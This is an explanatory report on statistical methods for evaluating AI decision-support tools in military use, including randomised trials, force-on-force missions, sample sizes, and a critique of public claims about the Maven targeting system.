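With the AI, technicians left 12 fewer failing parts in place. They also left 2 more sound parts in place. Because chance divided the parts, both groups should contain about the same number of sound ones, so the technicians with the AI must have replaced 2 fewer sound parts unnecessarily. Errors therefore fell by 14 per 1,000, even though nobody knows how many of the replaced parts were sound. In general:

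change in cost = change in failures − *c* × change in sound parts left in place,

where *c* is the cost of an unnecessary replacement divided by the cost of a failure. With *c* equal to 1, this gives −12 − 2 = −14.

The trial has no group in which the AI decides alone, but the computer can record its recommendation for every part, even when it hides the advice. As in the drone example, some outcomes are unknown, so the trial can give only a range for the difference between the AI and the people. D'Amour explains that using both groups gives a narrower range than comparing the AI with either group separately.

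The method has four assumptions:

- Chance decides who sees the recommendation. Without randomisation, evaluators must have recorded everything that influenced both that choice and the results.
- Every kind of case can end up in either group.
- The recommendation affects the result only through the decision. A technician who sees a warning, leaves the part in place and greases it would break this assumption.
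- Seeing a recommendation in one case doesn't affect decisions in others.

### The Wisconsin court trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment used a person's age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit. The data cover 1,891 first-arrest cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, note that the trial had only one judge, who saw the recommendation in even-numbered cases.

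The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases when it was hidden and 75.5 per cent when it was visible. But the judge released 705 people without a deposit in each group. The recommendation therefore seems to have changed who had to pay bail without changing how many people did.

Imai (2025), in a talk with the same title as the paper, gives the results for new crimes:

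| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation visible |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new crime | 211 | 202 |
| Released, no new crime | 494 | 503 |
| Cash bail | 238 | 243 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

Applying the maintenance calculation to these shares gives a fall in errors of about 1.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 9 to a rise of 5.5. That interval is wide enough to include a worthwhile gain or a modest harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a fuller method that adjusts for the details of each case and also found no significant improvement.

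The scoring system alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. In the 2025 published version, Ben-Michael and colleagues prefer the judge alone to the system alone if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. At lower ratios, it is unclear from the data which is better. The language model Llama 3 also recommended too much bail, but current models are much stronger.

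These interim results cover about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method. Because they come from one judge, the results also provide little evidence about how other judges would respond.

### What changes for military decisions

The third assumption often fails in combat because AI can change the timing of a decision as well as its content. Two crews may both decide to strike a launcher, but only the faster one may hit it before it drives away. Evaluators can account for this by defining the decision to include a deadline, for example by counting only strikes ordered within 45 minutes.

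Shared resources violate the fourth assumption. If a crew follows the AI's advice and sends its only drone north, the crew can't investigate an object in the south that belongs to the group without AI. Randomising whole crews avoids this problem if the crews don't share drones.

The method also covers only yes-or-no decisions, so it suits "replace or leave" and "investigate or ignore" better than choices between courses of action, which differ in many ways at once. Before the trial, commanders should agree on how serious each kind of error is relative to the other, because they could otherwise pick the weighting that favours their preferred system.

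### Why 1,000 decisions can count as 170

Decisions by the same crew tend to resemble each other, because a good crew gets most of them right and a tired crew makes repeated mistakes. When whole crews either have the tool or don't, evaluators should divide the number of decisions by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of decisions per crew and *r* is the correlation between decisions by the same crew. With 20 crews, 50 decisions each and an *r* of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 1,000 decisions then carry as much information as about 170 independent ones.

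If ten crews have the tool, ten don't, and about 80 per cent of their 1,000 decisions are correct, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about 12 percentage points either way. An evaluator who treated the decisions as independent would report a margin of 5 points and might mistake chance for a gain.

Recording more decisions from the same crews helps very little. Doubling them to 100 per crew raises the equivalent number of independent decisions only from 170 to 183, while doubling the number of crews raises it to 339. If each crew makes half its decisions with the tool and half without, differences between crews mostly cancel out and the loss of information is much smaller. *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa* reviewed 85 trial reports and found only 59 in which the researchers had considered this loss when choosing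 the sample size.

### When habits carry over

Randomising by case gives a precise estimate, but the effect may differ once the software advises on every case. Raji and Liu suggest that people follow advice more when they see it more often. In the earlier example, the officer and the software disagree about 26 of 100 aircraft. Suppose the officer follows 50 per cent of the advice they disagree with when the software advises on half of all cases, but 80 per cent when it advises on every case. The trial would predict 13 changed decisions per 100 aircraft, but full introduction would produce about 21. If frequent alerts tire people instead, the trial would overestimate how often they follow the advice after full introduction.

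An earlier analysis of the Wisconsin data found no significant effect of one case on another. Raji and Liu reply that the test reshuffled the cases but kept the share of cases with advice at one half, so it couldn't detect a habit that depends on how often advice is given.

A trial can test for such habits by randomising at two levels. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Directional AI Advice*, a trial covering over 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital. They randomly split the doctors into two groups, then offered a chatbot to half of one group's patients and none of the other's. Patients without access had similar results in both groups, so the doctors didn't seem to have changed their general practice. But only 17 per cent of patients with access used the chatbot, or about one in twelve of all those doctors' patients. A crew that sees advice every few minutes could form habits much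 faster.

Because uptake was low, being offered the chatbot cut the chance of a prescription by only 4.6 percentage points, while using it cut the chance by about 27 points (4.6 ÷ 0.17). Military evaluators should likewise compare everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who wasn't. If they looked only at people who chose to use it, they couldn't separate the tool's effect from the effect of those people's enthusiasm.

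Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with changes in users' behaviour over time. They separate four effects, shown here with invented accuracy scores for crews tested in the same month:

| Crew's past use | Accuracy without AI that month | Accuracy with AI that month |
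|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 88 |
| Every month | 77 | 84 |

- Immediate effect: 88 − 80 = 8 points gained on first use.
- Habituation effect: 84 − 88 = 4 points lost through repeated use.
- Global effect: 84 − 80 = 4 points gained overall.
- Skilling effect: 77 − 80 = 3 points lost when the AI is taken away.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "double wedge" to measure all four, in which some crews always have the AI, some never do, and the rest either gain it or lose it at staggered dates. A design with five periods needs at least ten crews, and more for useful precision. A force with few crews would do better to give half of them the AI throughout, although it would then learn only the global effect.

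### Software updates during the trial

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the software stays the same throughout the trial, but suppliers may update it every few weeks. Freezing the software protects the comparison, but the result may apply only to a version that nobody uses any more. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) makes this point about schools and recommends recording enough about each version to learn from results across versions.

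If every crew with the AI gets an update on the same day, evaluators can't separate the update's effect from anything else that changed for those crews that day. They should give the update to a randomly chosen half of the crews first, except for urgent security fixes, which every crew should get immediately. They should also record which version of the AI produced each recommendation.

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing results from a trial of an old model for cases in which the new model gives the same output. If the two models agree on 90 per cent of parts, the new trial can concentrate on the other 10 per cent. This works only if the cases and measurements are comparable and people respond to the same recommendation in the same way after the update. A crew might respond differently if it has heard that the new version is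 much better.

### When nobody can randomise

Sometimes a commander orders that the tool go to one brigade, and evaluators have to work with the records. A simple before-and-after comparison can mistake an existing trend for the tool's effect. Suppose planning time fell by a minute a month for a year, from 60 minutes to 49, before the tool was introduced. If the trend continued for another year, the average would be 12 minutes lower than in the first year, even if the tool did nothing.

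A monthly series lets evaluators project that trend forward. They would expect 48 minutes in the first month with the tool, so a result of 42 suggests a gain of 6 minutes. But a new chief of staff who arrived that month could also have caused the gain.

A second brigade without the tool helps to rule out changes that affected everyone. The calculation, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the second brigade's change from the first's:

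| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade with the tool | 60 minutes | 42 minutes | −18 |
| Brigade without it | 58 minutes | 50 minutes | −8 |
| Difference | | | −10 |

Evaluators would attribute 10 minutes of the 18-minute improvement to the tool. This is correct only if both brigades would have improved by the same amount without it. Evaluators can check whether the two brigades' times changed by similar amounts in earlier months, though that doesn't guarantee they would have continued to do so.

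A change in the threat can reverse the result. If the enemy starts jamming only the first brigade, and this adds 12 minutes to its planning, its planning time falls by only 6 minutes, to 54. The tool then appears to slow planning by 2 minutes.

Staffing changes can distort the estimate just as badly. Suppose two experienced planners move from the second brigade to the first when the first gets the tool, making the first brigade 5 minutes faster and the second 4 minutes slower. The apparent gain rises from 10 minutes to 19. Evaluators should keep a dated record of transfers, changes in enemy tactics and new equipment, and compare several brigades that have the tool with several that don't. With only one of each, they can't tell how much the difference would have varied by chance.

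### When to stop

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first good result makes a useless tool more likely to appear effective. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a tool with no effect has about a 14 per cent chance of showing a significant difference at least once in five evenly spaced tests. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the benefit, because the stop is most likely to come when chance has favoured the tool.

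The evaluators should write the stopping rules before the trial starts. A common rule ends a trial early for benefit only if the *p* value is below 0.001. Stopping for harm should require much less evidence. If a crew nearly fires on a friendly aircraft after following the AI's advice, the evaluators should suspend the trial and investigate, without waiting for statistical significance. The people who make that decision should be independent of both the supplier and the officers who championed the tool.

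### Is it wrong to withhold a useful tool?

If a tool saves lives, withholding it from half the force for an experiment could lead to avoidable deaths. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* accepts this objection when researchers are already confident of the benefit and would delay the tool mainly to measure its effect. But it considers a stepped wedge trial valid when the main purpose is to deliver the benefit and the tool has to be introduced in phases anyway.

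Early supply is usually limited, so some units get the tool before others. If a force can equip only 12 of its 30 brigades this year, 18 will wait whether or not anyone runs a trial. Choosing the 12 by lot doesn't make any more brigades wait, and it lets the force find out whether the tool is worth buying for the rest.

A commander might want the brigades in most danger to get the tools first, which is a good reason not to draw lots among all 30. The force could give the first 4 tools to the brigades in greatest need, then draw lots for the other 8 among brigades with similar needs. The estimate would apply only to the brigades in the draw.

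Scarcity is a weaker reason to withhold software than to withhold vehicles, because copying a program costs almost nothing. Shortages of secure computers and trainers, and the need for permission to use classified networks, often limit how many units can use it. Once every brigade could have the tool, the force needs another reason to withhold it from some of them, such as doubt about whether it helps. That doubt is often justified, because even a plausible tool can do harm, as the British planning assistant seems to have done when people were busy.

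Randomising access to AI is hardest to defend when a single wrong decision could sink a ship. Evaluators can test AI's effect on those decisions in simulators and force-on-force trials, and keep randomised rollouts for work such as maintenance, where people can usually correct a mistake before anyone gets hurt.

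## How can whole missions be compared?

In a force-on-force trial, two units fight with simulated weapons, and evaluators observe whether a unit takes its objective, holds its ground or loses half its soldiers. For a mission-level comparison, evaluators repeat such missions with and without a new system. This method comes closest to measuring what a commander wants from an AI tool, but it is expensive, so evaluators rarely have more than a few dozen missions.

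The best public examples compare vehicles, helicopters, torpedoes and headsets, not AI decision-support systems. The same test designs can still be used for AI, because matching two units fairly is the same problem whatever equipment they use. But better armour protects a crew directly, whereas a decision-support system can change a mission only if people decide differently and someone can act on the decision. Its effect on missions may therefore be smaller than its effect on decisions, and harder to detect.

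### Five ways to compare new equipment with old

DOT&E's baseline guidance, which tells testers to match the conditions on both sides, gives examples of five designs:

| System | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stryker armoured vehicle | Units with and without it carry out the same missions | One unit may be more skilled |
| Bradley M2A3 fighting vehicle | A unit with it fights a unit with the older M2A1 | The enemy has American equipment |
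| Apache Block III helicopter | Teams with the new and old versions attempt the same mission | The result may hold only in those conditions |
| Task Force XXI | Three training-centre rotations show how units normally perform | Three results say little about normal variation |
| Heavyweight torpedo | Old and new guidance systems run through identical simulated scenarios | The simulation may leave out something important |

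In the Apache trial, the team with the old helicopter could not complete a mission in hot, windy conditions at high altitude, while the team with the new one completed it "with power to spare". This single mission was persuasive because the result has a physical explanation. Hot air at high altitude is thin, which reduces lift and engine power, so the old helicopter would probably fail again. An AI planning tool will rarely have such a clear advantage, since a staff without it can sometimes produce a good plan too.

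The Task Force XXI baseline has the opposite problem, because it includes only three units. Suppose those units destroyed 40, 50 and 60 enemy vehicles. If results follow a bell curve, a later unit would have to destroy about 100 before evaluators could be confident that it had done better than normal. Most armies have run far more than three exercises, so they could build a stronger baseline if they had scored them all the same way.

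### The Stryker trial

The Army asked the National Research Council to review its plan for the Stryker trial, so the design is unusually well documented. The plan gave each side 42 missions, seven for each of two companies in each of three nine-day scenarios. According to the council, the missions were raids, perimeter defence and security operations, in towns and in the countryside. The opposition ranged from partisans among civilians to a mixture of partisans, paramilitaries and regular troops.

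The Army ran the trial at Fort Knox in 2003. DOT&E's *Stryker Armored Vehicle* reports that two Stryker companies took part in person and a third in simulation, and that a light infantry battalion served as the baseline by carrying out the same missions. DOT&E was still evaluating the results at the time and did not report which side did better.

The council had "major concerns" about using light infantry as the baseline, although the choice was outside its remit. Light infantry has no armoured vehicles, so outperforming it would not show that the Army needed the Stryker in particular. Congress required a separate comparison with a vehicle already in service. *Military Transformation* (2003), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Army had collected enough data to compare the Stryker with the older M113A3 carrier. Similarly,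 evaluators should compare an AI planning tool with good conventional software as well as maps and whiteboards.

Much of the Stryker scoring depended on expert observers, who followed each platoon and rated its tasks from 1 to 8. Ratings of 1 to 4 meant degrees of failure, and ratings of 5 to 8 meant degrees of success. A unit that improved from 3 to 4 on every task would raise its score as much as one that improved from 4 to 5, but only the second unit would have turned failure into success. The council suggested separate scales for failures and successes. It also wanted observers to reread their ratings of one force in a scenario just before rating the other, to keep their standards consistent.

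The observers could see which vehicles a unit had, so they could not score it blind. Evaluators of an AI tool could do better by recording both units' movements and showing the recordings to judges who don't know which headquarters had the tool.

The council also recommended two measures of losses:

loss exchange ratio = enemy losses ÷ friendly losses

force exchange ratio = share of enemy force lost ÷ share of friendly force lost

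If a company of 120 loses 12 soldiers while an enemy force of 200 loses 60, the loss exchange ratio is 60 ÷ 12 = 5 and the force exchange ratio is 30% ÷ 10% = 3. The council preferred the force exchange ratio for most purposes because past studies had linked it to the chance of winning. But when losses are small, a slight change in them can change the ratios a lot. If the enemy loses 10 soldiers and friendly losses fall from 2 to 1, the loss exchange ratio doubles. Evaluators should therefore publish the losses on both sides along with the ratio.

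### The Army's headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset that Microsoft developed for the US Army, is closer to decision support. It shows soldiers thermal and low-light images, a compass and information about their surroundings. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* describes a 2022 trial in which an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its existing equipment. Soldiers also used the headset and the existing equipment on three firing ranges, by day and by night.

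The company was more successful in its missions with its existing equipment than with the headset. On the range where soldiers manoeuvred in pairs, they hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly with the headset. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as dizziness, headache or eyestrain, and their complaints included difficulty telling friend from foe.

The three missions alone are weak evidence. If every mission had an even chance of success whatever the soldiers wore, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that the company would fail both headset missions and succeed in the one without headsets. No result from three pass-or-fail missions could be more lopsided, and the public summary contains no mission scores. DOT&E's conclusion is more convincing because the shooting results and the soldiers' complaints agree with it.

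The comparison also came late, after the Pentagon had authorised the Army in December 2020 to buy up to 10,000 headsets. After the 2022 trial, the Army planned to improve those headsets and to redesign the system as IVAS 1.2. It then cancelled the 1.2 assessment due in April 2025, and a later edition of DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* reports that the Army does not intend to test, produce or field any version. An Army spokesperson told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the 1.2 prototypes were good enough but cost too much to produce at scale.

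Even a small comparison is far more useful before a purchase than after it. Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that nearly 10,000 headsets are obsolete and will stay in storage. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the programme has yet to deliver a usable capability after three attempts in eight years. The Army has moved on to a successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command.

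### Why 42 missions are too few

Suppose that a unit succeeds in 50 per cent of its missions without a tool and 70 per cent with it. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, evaluators need approximately this many missions per side:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p* × (1 − *p*) + *q* × (1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²,

where *p* and *q* are the two success rates. Here that gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.21) ÷ 0.04, or about 90.

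With the Stryker trial's 42 missions per side, evaluators would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting the difference. The smallest improvement they could reliably detect would be from 50 to about 78 per cent. The National Academies' *Use of Experimental Design in Operational Testing* describes an even smaller test of another Apache version, the Longbow, with 15 force-on-force trials for the new helicopter and 15 for its predecessor. With that few trials, evaluators would detect an improvement from 50 to 70 per cent only about one time in five. The Longbow's testers also used 46 measures of performance, so about two would look statistically significant by chance even if the two helicopters were equally good.

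The National Research Council concluded that the planned Stryker trial was too small for the usual statistical tests to show whether the Army should start full production. It suspected that the same was true of trials for most major weapons.

The Army's testers were more optimistic. They expected the difference between observers' ratings of the two forces to have an unexplained standard deviation of 1.2 points. With 36 missions, the standard error would be 1.2 ÷ √36 = 0.2 points. They reasoned that the trial could detect a difference of 0.75 points, since that is more than twice the standard error. By the same rule, they considered 12 missions enough for narrower comparisons, such as those within one kind of mission.

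That rule is too generous, because a true difference of exactly twice the standard error reaches statistical significance only about half the time. With 36 missions, the Army would almost certainly have detected a difference of 0.75, but with 12 its chance would have been about 58 per cent. The National Research Council objected instead that the Army had not measured the variation in ratings directly, and recommended a small pilot study.

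The Army also calculated that it had a better than 75 per cent chance of detecting a fall in casualties from 13 to 10 per cent, but it apparently treated each casualty as independent. A battle that starts badly tends to produce many casualties. Casualties in the same battle, like decisions by the same crew, therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

A small trial without a baseline is even harder to interpret. Army Recognition's *Stryker Family of Vehicles (FoV) program in the FY2019 annual report* reports that a unit with an upgraded Stryker succeeded in 11 of 12 missions. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to nearly 100 per cent, and a unit with the previous version might have done equally well.

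### Learning more from each mission

One remedy is to measure how well a mission went instead of only whether it succeeded. Suppose that units have two hours to take an objective and that their times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. Without the tool, the average is 120 minutes, so half succeed. With it, the average falls to about 104 minutes, so 70 per cent succeed. Detecting this difference takes about 57 missions in each group if we compare times, instead of 90 if we compare success rates.

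The National Academies make the same point about missiles, noting that how far a missile misses its target is more informative than a record of hits and misses. But a continuous measure helps only if it is closely tied to success. For example, taking a hill 16 minutes sooner is no use if the unit can't hold it. As with decision times, evaluators also have to account for the units that never finish.

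Evaluators can also pair missions, so that the side with the tool and the side without it attempt the same scenario and a hard scenario counts against both. Suppose 45 per cent of scenarios would go well with or without the tool, 25 per cent would go badly either way, 25 per cent would go well only with it and 5 per cent only without it. The success rates are still 70 and 50 per cent, but evaluators need about 56 pairs instead of 90 missions per side. If they also compare times, and the times in each pair correlate at 0.5, they need about 31 pairs.

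Pairing assumes that the first run doesn't affect the second. If the same opposing force plays a scenario twice, its commander will know what worked last time. Changing the opposing force's starting positions makes that knowledge less useful, but it also makes the two missions less alike.

Choosing scenarios where the tool should make the most difference can reduce the number of missions needed even further. The Army planned to divide its Stryker missions roughly in proportion to how it expected to use the vehicle, although it expected little advantage in low-intensity missions. Suppose an AI tool raises the success rate from 50 to 80 per cent in complex missions and makes no difference in simple ones. In a trial split evenly between the two, the average rise would be 15 percentage points, and detecting it would take about 167 missions per side. A trial of complex missions alone would need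 about 36 per side.

This works only if the testers already have a good idea of where the tool helps. They also have to present the result as a gain in complex missions rather than an average for the whole force. A few simple missions are still worth running, in case the tool does harm there.

### When simulation can replace missions

A simulation can supply hundreds of missions if it behaves like the real world in the ways that matter. In the torpedo example, the Navy was replacing the guidance and control section. Testers connected real guidance hardware to a simulated environment and ran the old and new versions through identical scenarios. They then fired a limited number of torpedoes in water to check the simulation.

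DOT&E's *The Value of Rigorous Statistical and Analytical Techniques in Test & Evaluation* (2016) gives a method for making such a check with very few live tests. The Navy had a computer model of how ships defend themselves against cruise missiles, but only four live test events to compare it with. DOT&E proposed a regression for the range at which the ship first detects a missile:

detection range = *a* + *b* × test type + *c* × missile type + *d* × (test type × missile type) + random error,

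where test type is 0 for a live test and 1 for a simulation. A large *b* means that the simulation gives systematically longer or shorter ranges than live tests. A large *d* means that this gap depends on the missile.

With only four live events, the lack of a significant gap is weak evidence that the simulation is right. Even perfect agreement on detection range would not show that the simulation correctly predicts whether the ship's own missiles hit. DOT&E notes that detection range is only one of many measures it would check.

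Extrapolating to larger battles adds more assumptions. The National Academies describe a plan to test an anti-tank missile against 21 remotely controlled vehicles and use a simulation to predict its effect on a battalion of about 150. Each missile carried 13 submunitions, and a second hit on the same tank did not count. If all 13 hit tanks at random, they would strike about 10 different tanks out of 21, but 12 or 13 out of 150. A simulation that models target selection incorrectly will therefore mispredict the large battle even if it matches the small one.

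Decision support is harder to simulate than a torpedo because part of the system is human. Testers can replay guidance software thousands of times, but a staff gets tired and remembers the scenario. Testers could put real officers in the simulator, which again limits the number of runs, or they could program simulated officers. But then they have to assume how often those officers follow wrong advice, which the trial is partly meant to find out. A reasonable compromise is to measure that rate in an operator study, then run the simulation across the whole range of plausible rates. If the tool improves the mission only when officers catch 90 per cent of its errors, and real crews catch half, the tool won't improve the mission, however many simulations are run.

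### How a better decision can fail to change the mission

In an invented three-day mission, an artillery battalion hunts for missile launchers. It has enough shells to engage 30 of them.

| Launchers | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| In the area | 100 | 100 |
| Detected | 60 | 60 |
| Correct strike order sent in time | 30 | 48 |
| Engaged by a gun with shells | 27 | 30 |
| Destroyed | 18 | 20 |

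The tool increases the number of correct, timely orders by 60 per cent, but the battalion destroys only two more launchers because it runs out of shells. With enough shells, and with guns in range for 90 per cent of the orders as before, the battalion would engage about 43 launchers and destroy about 29. Evaluators who recorded only the launchers destroyed might miss the shell shortage and reject a useful tool.

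Slow airspace clearance, a shortage of guns or bad weather would have a similar effect. If cloud cuts detections from 60 to 20, even a perfect tool can produce at most 20 correct orders. The Stryker reviewers pointed out that postponing missions in heavy weather makes a comparison fairer but prevents testers from learning how the system performs in it. It is better to run both sides in bad weather and report those missions separately.

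An enemy can also adapt. Once it notices that strikes arrive sooner, it can move its launchers more often and cancel out the time saved. Or it could put out decoys that the software mistakes for launchers, and the battalion would waste shells on them faster than before.

A scripted enemy can't adapt, but it makes teams with and without the AI tool easier to compare. An enemy commander who is free to respond makes the trial more realistic, but the teams then fight different battles. Evaluators could use a script for most missions, then run some in which the enemy commander knows about the tool and tries to defeat it.

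### Making sense of no difference

If both sides do equally well, the tool may be useless, something else may have held the unit back, or the trial may have been too small. With 42 missions per side and a success rate near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators need to follow each target from detection to result. They should log:

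- when the unit detected the target, and how accurately it located it
- what the software recommended, what the commander ordered and when
- which weapons were in range, how much ammunition they had and what else delayed them
- the weather, the state of the network and any change in the enemy's behaviour
- where the rounds landed and what they destroyed

If the number of correct, timely orders didn't increase, the problem is with the software or the way people used it. If that number increased but the number of engagements didn't, evaluators should look at ammunition, guns and clearances. If the unit destroyed more targets but still failed its mission, those targets may not have been the ones that mattered to the mission.

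Each measure needs a clear definition. The Army planned to count incidents in which Stryker units avoided the enemy. The council objected that the count would mean little because nobody could say how many chances the units had to do so. It suggested questions with definite answers, such as whether the enemy broke through a perimeter, how many times, and how far it got before anyone noticed. It was also wary of counting successful messages. A message can arrive complete and on time but still be irrelevant or misleading, and so can an AI recommendation.

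### Losses, friendly fire and civilian harm

A unit can take its objective and still lose too many soldiers, fire on its own side or harm civilians. The council recommended reporting the number of friendly-fire casualties and dividing it by the number of rounds fired at the enemy, with a similar measure for civilians. Both figures are necessary for an AI tool that lets a unit fire more often:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
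|---|---|---|
| Rounds fired at the enemy | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Friendly-fire casualties | 4 | 6 |
| Casualties per 1,000 rounds | 4 | 3 |

In this invented case, each round has become safer but more soldiers are hit by their own side.

A trial can measure civilian harm only if it includes role-players or simulated residents near some of the targets and testers record who was inside the blast area of each simulated strike. Testers should also record whether the software recommended the target and whether it had information about the civilians. Without these details, they can't tell a bad recommendation from a good one that somebody carried out badly.

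These events are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. If a unit completes 42 missions without a friendly-fire casualty, such casualties could still occur in about 7 per cent of missions. Near misses provide more data. Evaluators can count how often a crew aimed at a friendly vehicle before stopping, or measure how close each strike came to civilians.

The council advised against combining different outcomes into a single score, because the weights would reflect the analyst's values instead of the commander's. If a tool raises the number of launchers destroyed from 18 to 29 and the number of civilians hit from 2 to 5, the people deciding whether to use it need to see all four numbers.

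## What can be concluded when the baseline is classified or was never recorded?

To compare a unit's results with and without an AI tool, evaluators need both sets of results. The public has almost none of either for the Maven Smart System, which American commanders use to find and choose targets. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is secret. But officials do release single figures, and other people repeat them as evidence that the system works.

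### Twenty people against 2,000

The claim that 20 people with AI can do targeting work that once took 2,000 comes from one paragraph in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven. The study says that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, matched the performance of the Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff and is "widely viewed as the most efficient in U.S. military history".

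The paragraph has no footnote and doesn't define performance, which could mean targets handled per hour, time from detection to strike, or the share of targets correctly identified. A cell could match the old one on speed while making more mistakes. The corps shared Maven data with the research team and let it attend training events, so the claim may rest on real measurements. But Probasco was studying how the corps built the system, and thought the details of a system still in use shouldn't be published.

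The two cells differed in much more than AI:

| | Iraq war cell | 18th Airborne Corps cell |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | War | Exercises, from simulations to live fire |
| Targets | Enemy forces | Practice targets |
| Era | From 2003 | 2020s |
| Data | Largely separate systems | Many sources on one screen |
| People counted | Staff who supported the cell | People in the cell |

The practice targets were probably easier to find than a hidden enemy. In a 2020 exercise, the software identified a decommissioned tank, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes searches for training equipment at two American bases.

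Data links had also improved. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how analysts before Maven combined the output of disconnected systems, sometimes from paper printouts. Putting everything on one map would reduce the number of staff needed even without algorithms to identify objects such as tanks.

The difference in who was counted may matter most. At least 21 software companies helped develop Maven, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. The figure of 20 seems to leave these engineers out. Suppose that the Iraq cell had 200 people in the room and 1,800 supporting them, and that the corps had 20 in the room and 180 supporting them. Comparing the two rooms or the two totals gives a tenfold reduction in staff, but comparing the corps' room with the Iraq total gives a hundredfold reduction.

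The claim has also changed as people have repeated it. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance describes "only 20 soldiers instead of 2,000", as if all 2,000 had been soldiers in the cell. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but Probasco gives no such figure. Going from 2,000 people to 20 is also a hundredfold cut, so someone may have mistaken a cut in staff for a cut in time.

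Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, was more restrained and gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

In its next exercise, the corps could separate the AI's effect from that of better data links by running a second cell of 20 with the AI's detections and recommendations switched off.

### How accurate is Maven?

The most specific public figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Maven's accuracy was about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions.

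The figures come without the number of images, the time the analysts had or the source of the reference answers. The corps would have known what each vehicle was if it had parked them itself. But if the images came from a real conflict, each reference answer was probably another analyst's label, so the 84 per cent would partly measure how often analysts agree with each other.

The figures are also old. Katrina Manson, who wrote the Bloomberg article, told Tech Policy Press that she saw an unclassified demonstration at the corps around 2023. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since then but gives no newer accuracy score.

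There is no published score for analysts using Maven. If the analysts' mistakes and the software's were unrelated, analysts and software together could score anywhere from about 50 to 94 per cent, depending on how the analysts settled disagreements.

Software that is less accurate than an analyst can still be useful if it scans images that nobody would otherwise check. A satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. If a force had enough analysts for only a tenth of its images, and they found 84 per cent of the vehicles in those, they would find about 8 per cent of all the vehicles. Software that scanned every image and found 60 per cent of the vehicles would find about seven times as many.

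The analysts would then have to deal with its false alarms. Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. Software with a 60 per cent detection rate could have the same problem. If it found 60 of 100 tanks and also marked 80 harmless objects, 57 per cent of its alerts would be false.

Probasco reports that soldiers sometimes switched the algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. That was sensible, but an average accuracy measured only while the algorithms were running would leave out the conditions in which they did worst. Evaluators should report how long the algorithms were off and why.

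### Counting strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report a total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Sources compare the first day with very different baselines. CSIS calls the number of targets that day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 a day. Kane and Chaudhry describe a tempo more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which suggests a rate of several hundred targets a day in 2003.

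It is also unclear what counts as a target. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. A processed target is not necessarily struck, and one target may need several strikes.

Even a consistent count would not isolate the effect of AI, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the United States had spent decades compiling lists of fixed targets in case of war, so people may have selected many of the first day's targets years earlier. By July, the head of US Central Command had reportedly warned that the list was "mostly exhausted", according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A later fall in daily strikes would therefore not mean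 that Maven had got worse.

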